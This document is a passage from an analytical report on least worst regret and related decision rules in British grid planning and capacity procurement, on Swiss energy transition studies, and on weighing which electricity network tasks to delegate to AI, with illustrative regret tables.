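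Flood defences could distort minimax regret the way grid switching did in the authority's original table, because a correctly sized wall might save more money than the other three tasks combined. If the authority does not intend to let AI set the height of a wall, it should leave that task off the list.

The authority can still use AI as a second opinion on the wall's height. If the AI's estimate is well above the engineers', the authority could build to the engineers' height on foundations strong enough to carry a taller wall. This costs more at the start but makes it much cheaper to raise the wall later if it proves too low. How much more to pay depends on how far wrong the design flood could be, which neither the AI nor the engineers can determine from 44 years of records.

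## Infrastructure planning

Britain's electricity system operator has for years used minimax regret, which it calls least worst regret, to decide which network projects to start and how much generating capacity to buy. Network operators could hand many tasks to AI, from connection paperwork to live control of the grid.

### The Network Options Assessment

When the lines between two regions are full, the operator pays some generators to produce less and others to produce more. New lines reduce these constraint costs, but a line that nobody needs wastes money for decades. In the yearly Network Options Assessment, the operator recommended which projects to start and which to delay. It used four scenarios for future supply and demand and gave them no probabilities. National Grid ESO's *Network Options Assessment Methodology* (2020) describes the steps:

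1. For each scenario, a computer model forecasts 20 years of constraint costs with none of the proposed projects built. The operator assumes that costs stay level for the rest of a project's 40-year life.
2. The operator adds one project at a time and stops when further projects would cost more than they save.
3. It finds the best year for each project to enter service.
4. It calls a project critical if a delay this year would make the best year unreachable in at least one scenario.
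5. With n critical projects, there are 2ⁿ combinations of "proceed" and "delay". The operator chooses among them by least worst regret.

The calculation evaluates only the coming year's decision. It assumes that from the second year onwards, planners can take the best steps for whichever scenario they are in. This is optimistic, because planners rarely know after one year how a country will heat its homes.

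The methodology includes an example with two critical projects. Scenario A needs both as early as possible. Scenario B needs the first early and the second three years later, while scenario C needs the first only after seven years and never needs the second. The net benefits are in millions of pounds:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start both | 200 | 98 | 135 | **15** |
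| Start the first only | 149 | 100 | 145 | 51 |
| Start the second only | 98 | 65 | 140 | 102 |
| Delay both | 47 | 68 | 150 | 153 |

The operator recommends starting both. It then works out which probabilities would lead to the same decision under expected value. If only A and C are possible and A has probability p, starting both beats starting the first alone when

200p + 135(1 − p) > 149p + 145(1 − p),

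which means that p must be above 16%. Anyone who objects to the second project can therefore argue about whether scenario A is that likely. This check matters most when a single scenario justifies a project. The operator's own review, NESO's *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review*, conceded that the yearly method could be "proactive and reticent at different points in time", and added two further steps to guard against spurious recommendations.

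### What the new operator kept

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which replaced National Grid ESO, still uses least worst regret to set capacity targets. It also kept the rule for its transitional network plan, but consultants have advised it to use a different method for the permanent plan.

Since 2021, NESO and its predecessor have used a variant called least worst weighted regret to help discuss marginal projects. It multiplies each regret by its scenario's weight, then repeats the calculation for many sets of weights. In the example above, with all the weight on scenarios A and C, it favours starting both projects when A's weight is above 23%, only the first between 3% and 23%, and neither below 3%. Expected value gives a similar pattern, with thresholds of 16% and 5%. NESO's *Options Assessments* (2025) describes the unweighted rule as assuming that every scenario is equally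 likely. This misreads the rule, because a planner who believed that would average the regrets instead of taking the largest.

The same document reuses the 2020 figures in a worked example but labels them as costs. This makes the smallest number in each column the best, so the example recommends the slower schedule for both projects, contradicting the document's statement that scenario A needs both as early as possible. The error affects only an illustration, but it shows how easily mislabelled figures can reverse the recommendation from a regret table.

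Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, advised NESO on the permanent plan. They objected that the results of least worst regret depend on the exact scenarios in ways that are hard to foresee, and that the rule is too cautious for lines that Britain needs to build ahead of demand. The second objection is weaker, because least worst regret includes the cost of failing to build, and in the example above it leads to starting everything.

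Palmer and colleagues recommend robust Bayesian analysis, which involves calculating expected costs under many sets of probabilities to find an option that is best, or nearly best, under most of them. They tested this method and least worst regret on the 32 possible combinations of five projects, in four scenarios. The least worst regret choice was to build all five, which was also the cheapest choice under 99.4% of the sets of probabilities. When they raised the cost of building all five by £10 million in one scenario, an increase of 0.04%, the least worst regret choice changed to a combination of four projects.

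The other method also switched, so the test does not show that it is more stable. It did show that the choice had become close, because the four projects were cheapest under only 57% of the sets. The choice also mattered little, because both combinations' expected costs stayed within £10 million of the lowest under all the probabilities tested, out of a total of about £25 billion.

Palmer and colleagues label figures such as the 57% "confidence", which readers could mistake for a 57% chance of being right. Like the shares in Starr's domain criterion, the figure is a share of sets of probabilities. The University of Edinburgh team that checked the recommendation included Stan Zachary, who with Edward Anderson had already criticised minimax regret, so the team was not new to the question.

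NESO has a further reason to reconsider the least worst regret rule. It is replacing its range of scenarios with a single pathway for the nearer term, and has said the rule may not be the best tool without several scenarios to compare. NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026) covers electricity, gas and hydrogen networks together. Ofgem, the energy regulator, approved the methodology in its *CSNP Methodology Approval Decision* (2026) on condition that NESO provide more detail. New Power's *New generation cost data delays NESO spatial plans* reports that the network plan is due by the end of 2028. For a related plan covering the location of power stations, the letter *Assessing Low Regrets Actions in the Strategic Spatial Energy Plan* (2026) removed the need for a separate "low regrets pathway". NESO will instead advise on low-regret actions within each pathway.

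### Buying enough capacity

Anderson and Zachary examined how the operator used the rule in 2015 to decide how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. The cost in pounds of securing x megawatts in scenario i was

C_i(x) = 17,000 × E_i(x) + 49,000 × x.

E_i(x) is the expected unmet demand in megawatt-hours. The operator valued each lost megawatt-hour at £17,000 and priced each megawatt of new capacity at £49,000. An extra megawatt saves one megawatt-hour for every hour of shortage, so more capacity is worth buying until the expected shortage falls to 49,000/17,000, or about 2.9 hours a year, which is close to the government's reliability standard of three hours.

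That would be enough if the operator knew which scenario would occur. It had 19 to consider: five core scenarios and 14 variations, such as a harsher winter or less renewable generation. Least worst regret gave 47.8 gigawatts. The two most extreme variations alone determine that answer. It would stay the same if the other 17 scenarios were removed, or if they changed without any becoming more extreme than those two.

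An invented example shows how much power this gives to whoever writes the extremes. Suppose each extra gigawatt halves the expected unmet demand. If the operator buys d gigawatts more than the ideal amount for a scenario, its regret in millions of pounds is

49 × [d + (2⁻ᵈ − 1)/ln 2],

where d is negative if it buys too little. If the ideal amounts are 46 gigawatts in the lowest scenario and 50 in the highest, the two regrets are equal at 48.4 gigawatts, where each is about £62 million. Replacing the highest with one that needs 52 gigawatts raises the answer to 49.9, which adds about £73 million to the bill.

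To reduce the influence of extreme scenarios, Anderson and Zachary tie each one to a core scenario and limit its relative probability. Suppose the core scenarios need 47 and 49 gigawatts, and neither extreme can be more likely than its core scenario. Moving the highest scenario from 50 to 52 gigawatts then raises the answer by 1.3 gigawatts instead of 1.5. If each extreme can be at most a quarter as likely as its core scenario, the increase is 0.9 gigawatts. The extremes still keep much of their influence because the cost of a shortage grows so quickly.

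NESO's recent experience shows the same sensitivity in the opposite direction. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), NESO now simulates more of the risks directly and puts fewer scenarios into the regret calculation. To keep reliability at the level of earlier years, it added 0.4 gigawatts to the rule's answer for 2027–28, which brought the target for that auction to 5.0 gigawatts. The panel supported the addition but called it ad hoc and asked for a formal way to set such premiums. When planners adjust a rule's answer to match the caution of previous years, the result depends heavily on those earlier decisions.

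The panel also notes that NESO's reputation would suffer in a blackout, while NESO pays none of the cost of buying too much capacity. The panel found no evidence that NESO had substantially exploited this position, but the incentive is still a good reason for someone outside NESO to review the extreme scenarios.

### Three strategies in 1,000 scenarios

Planners who model more scenarios can look beyond the largest regret. In *Low-regret pathways for the energy transition under uncertainty*, Wiest, Turan and colleagues (2026) modelled Switzerland's path to net-zero emissions by 2050 in 1,000 scenarios that varied population, the economy, technology costs, import costs, behaviour, climate and weather.

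They first found the cheapest path in each scenario, then grouped the energy systems along those paths into six typical states. The paths followed 20 different sequences of states, from which they chose three as strategies. The first keeps gas boilers in many homes and removes carbon dioxide to compensate. The second switches to heat pumps and builds solar panels in the Alps early. The third follows the gas strategy until 2040 and then electrifies. They then made the model follow each strategy closely in all 1,000 scenarios and calculated how much more it cost than that scenario's cheapest path.

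The regrets below are in billions of Swiss francs over the whole transition:

| | Median | Mean | Average of the worst tenth | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and carbon removal | **1.89** | **2.43** | 6.30 | 13.08 |
| Early electrification | 2.66 | 3.21 | 6.62 | **8.60** |
| Late switch | 2.80 | 2.97 | **5.46** | 11.60 |

The ranking depends on the measure, since each strategy comes first on at least one. The gas strategy has the lowest regret in 54% of scenarios but does badly when heat pumps and solar panels turn out to be cheap, while early electrification does badly when they turn out to be expensive. The late switch is the best of the three in only 7% of scenarios, yet it limits the damage in the worst tenth. A planner who hears only that a strategy is "low-regret" cannot tell which measure it does well on.

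The mean and the percentiles depend on how Wiest and colleagues drew their scenarios. They spread them evenly across the range of each driver, which is much like assigning probabilities. The largest regret depends less on those weights, but it comes from a single one of the 1,000 scenarios, and a larger sample could contain a worse one. The stakes are also modest, because even the highest mean regret is about 0.6% of the transition's total cost of 505 billion francs.

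Their benchmark avoids one weakness of minimax regret. They compare each strategy with the cheapest path the model can find, instead of with the best of the three, so adding a fourth strategy would not change these figures, although adding a new technology to the model could. The cheapest path also assumes perfect foresight until 2050, which no planner has, so some of the measured regret was unavoidable.

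Sometimes the choice of measure hardly affects which option ranks first. Wiest, Nolzen and colleagues (2025), in *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future*, compared uses for Swiss wood waste, manure and other biomass. Making both fuels and chemicals came first, or tied for first, on every measure except the 90th percentile, where it came second. Their firmest result is that the present practice of burning most biomass for heat and power is dominated, meaning that it costs more than any of the five proposed strategies in all 1,000 scenarios. Its regret was at least 1,454 million francs a year in every scenario, while none of the five ever exceeded 816 million.

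### Five tasks for AI

Dominance is unlikely to settle which infrastructure tasks should go to AI, because the most valuable ones can also cause the largest losses. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired a cyber security problem they still have. They also expect AI to displace workers and leave people with fewer chances to intervene while something is going wrong.

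The comparison below applies this report's four tests to an electricity network operator. "Fallback" means how people would do the work if the AI stopped.

| | Possible loss | Reversibility | Human fallback | Ability to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit and connection paperwork | Delays and wrongly refused projects | High until construction starts | Clerks take over, with a backlog | Staff compare a sample with the rules |
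| Load forecasting | Extra reserves, or too little power on a cold evening | The next forecast can be right | The old forecasting system | Measured demand, within a day |
| Maintenance scheduling | Breakdowns and badly timed outages | High until equipment fails | Fixed inspection intervals | Breakdowns reveal missed faults, but wasted inspections stay hidden |
| Network design studies | Missing or useless lines for decades | High until construction starts | Planners, if they keep their skills | Engineers can rerun the model but not verify its assumptions |
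| Live control | A regional blackout | Very low | Operators must act within seconds | Simulation beforehand |

An operator who thinks only about arithmetic errors will underestimate the risk of giving design studies to AI. AI could speed up the thousands of model runs behind a network plan, and engineers could repeat a sample of them. But if the AI also proposes the scenarios, its choices may determine the result, as the capacity example shows. An operator could let AI run the model while people choose the most extreme scenarios.

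Fallback plans need the most attention where AI controls infrastructure in real time. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. A large blackout could disable the AI just when engineers need help restarting the network, so the restart plan has to work without it.

The fallback also depends on people who know the work. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that if employers assume permanent automation is close, training could collapse and leave too few people for essential work. An operator could reduce this risk by running its control room without AI on scheduled days, which would also show whether the fallback works in practice.

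Checking for ordinary errors won't necessarily reveal an attack. Lee (2026) says in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are improving security monitoring of their operating systems, and that state-backed attackers are already mapping the control loops of physical equipment. Lee heads a company that sells such security, which is a reason for some caution about how urgent the problem is. The concern still supports the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to begin with low-risk work, because an AI that reads permit applications, for example, needs no connection to the equipment that controls the grid.

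### When every operator uses the same model

All of these comparisons cover one operator at a time. If many operators use the same model, an error in it can affect them all at once. Pendleton and colleagues cite several large cloud outages as evidence that depending on a handful of companies is dangerous. An outage is obvious, but a shared forecasting error could go unnoticed until several regions run short of power on the same evening.

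Suppose ten operators could each adopt an AI system that earns 2 million in a year when it works and loses 10 million in a year when it fails. Each system has a 5% chance of failing in any year. A national planner must choose either AI or people for all ten operators. If k systems fail in a year, AI earns a total of 20 − 12k million, measured against a baseline of zero for people.

If the systems fail independently, four or more failures occur in about one year in 1,000. A planner who ignores anything rarer than one year in 200 would therefore list at most three failures, with a loss of 16 million. If all ten operators use one model and it fails for all of them at once, the planner has to list ten failures. In the middle row below, five operators use one model and five use another, and both models would fail together in only one year in 400.

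| | Worst total listed | Largest regret of using AI | Largest regret of using people | Expected value of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate systems | −16 | **16** | 20 | 14 |
| Two models, five operators each | −40 | 40 | **20** | 14 |
| One shared model | −100 | 100 | **20** | 14 |

A planner using minimax regret chooses AI when the systems are separate and people when the systems share a model. The expected value is 14 million in every row, because sharing a model changes when losses occur but not their average. If the planner can divide the work, they minimize their maximum regret by giving AI 56% of it with separate systems but only 17% with a shared model.

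This result depends on the one-in-200 cutoff. Ten separate systems could all fail in the same year, although the chance is about one in ten trillion. If a planner listed that state, the largest regret would be 100 million in every row, and separate and shared systems would rank as equally dangerous under minimax regret. The planner therefore needs probabilities to decide which states to list, even though minimax regret is meant to work without them.

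Expected value also changes if simultaneous failures do more damage than separate ones. Operators usually help one another with spare power and repair crews, but they can't if they all have the same emergency. If failing together costs each operator 20 million instead of 10 million, the expected value of the shared model falls from 14 million to 9 million, and it becomes negative once the loss exceeds 38 million each.

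Buying from different vendors helps only if their systems fail for different reasons. Two forecasting products might use the same underlying model or run in the same data centre. Operators could ask vendors about both before signing a contract. They could also stagger updates, so that a faulty version reaches one control room before the others.

### How the choice of criterion changes the order

An operator can assign invented payoffs to the five tasks to see which parts of the order depend on the criterion. Each task has a payoff, in millions a year, for reliable AI, visible errors and hidden errors. The payoffs assume the operator keeps running its old load forecasts as a check.

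| | Payoffs | Expected value at 60%, 25%, 15% | Expected value at 35%, 35%, 30% | Largest regret, live control allowed | Largest regret, live control barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | 4, 2, −1 | 2.75 | 1.8 | 16 | 8 |
| Load forecasting | 6, 4, −2 | 4.3 | **2.9** | 14 | **6** |
| Maintenance scheduling | 9, 3, −7 | 5.1 | 2.1 | **11** | 7 |
| Design studies | 12, 2, −15 | **5.45** | 0.4 | 15 | 15 |
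| Live control | 20, −10, −60 | 0.5 | −14.5 | 60 | not available |
| Delegate nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 12 |

Load forecasting scores better than paperwork in all four columns. Paperwork has the higher expected value only if the chance of hidden errors is above two-thirds. Paperwork would also go first if the loss limit were below 2 million. Under maximin, people would again keep every task.

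There is a strong case for making live control wait, though not every criterion supports it. Any loss limit below 60 million rules it out, and it has by far the largest regret. But if the operator thinks the AI has an 80% chance of being reliable and only a 5% chance of making hidden errors, live control has the highest expected value (11.5 million), as grid switching did for the regional authority.

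The order of maintenance scheduling and design studies is much less stable. Design studies lead by 0.35 million under the first set of probabilities and trail by 1.7 million under the second. Minimax regret ranks maintenance ahead of design studies in both columns. Its ranking of maintenance against load forecasting is again menu-dependent, because it changes with whether live control is on the list.

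Even load forecasting can lose its lead over paperwork when operators share a model. Suppose neighbouring operators all buy the same forecasting system, and a hidden error leaves them all short of power on the same evening. If this raises the loss from 2 million to 15 million, the expected value of load forecasting under the first set of probabilities drops from 4.3 million to 2.35 million, below that of paperwork. With live control barred, load forecasting's largest regret rises from 6 million to 15 million, and maintenance scheduling ranks first under minimax regret. An operator therefore needs to know which systems its neighbours use before ranking its own tasks.
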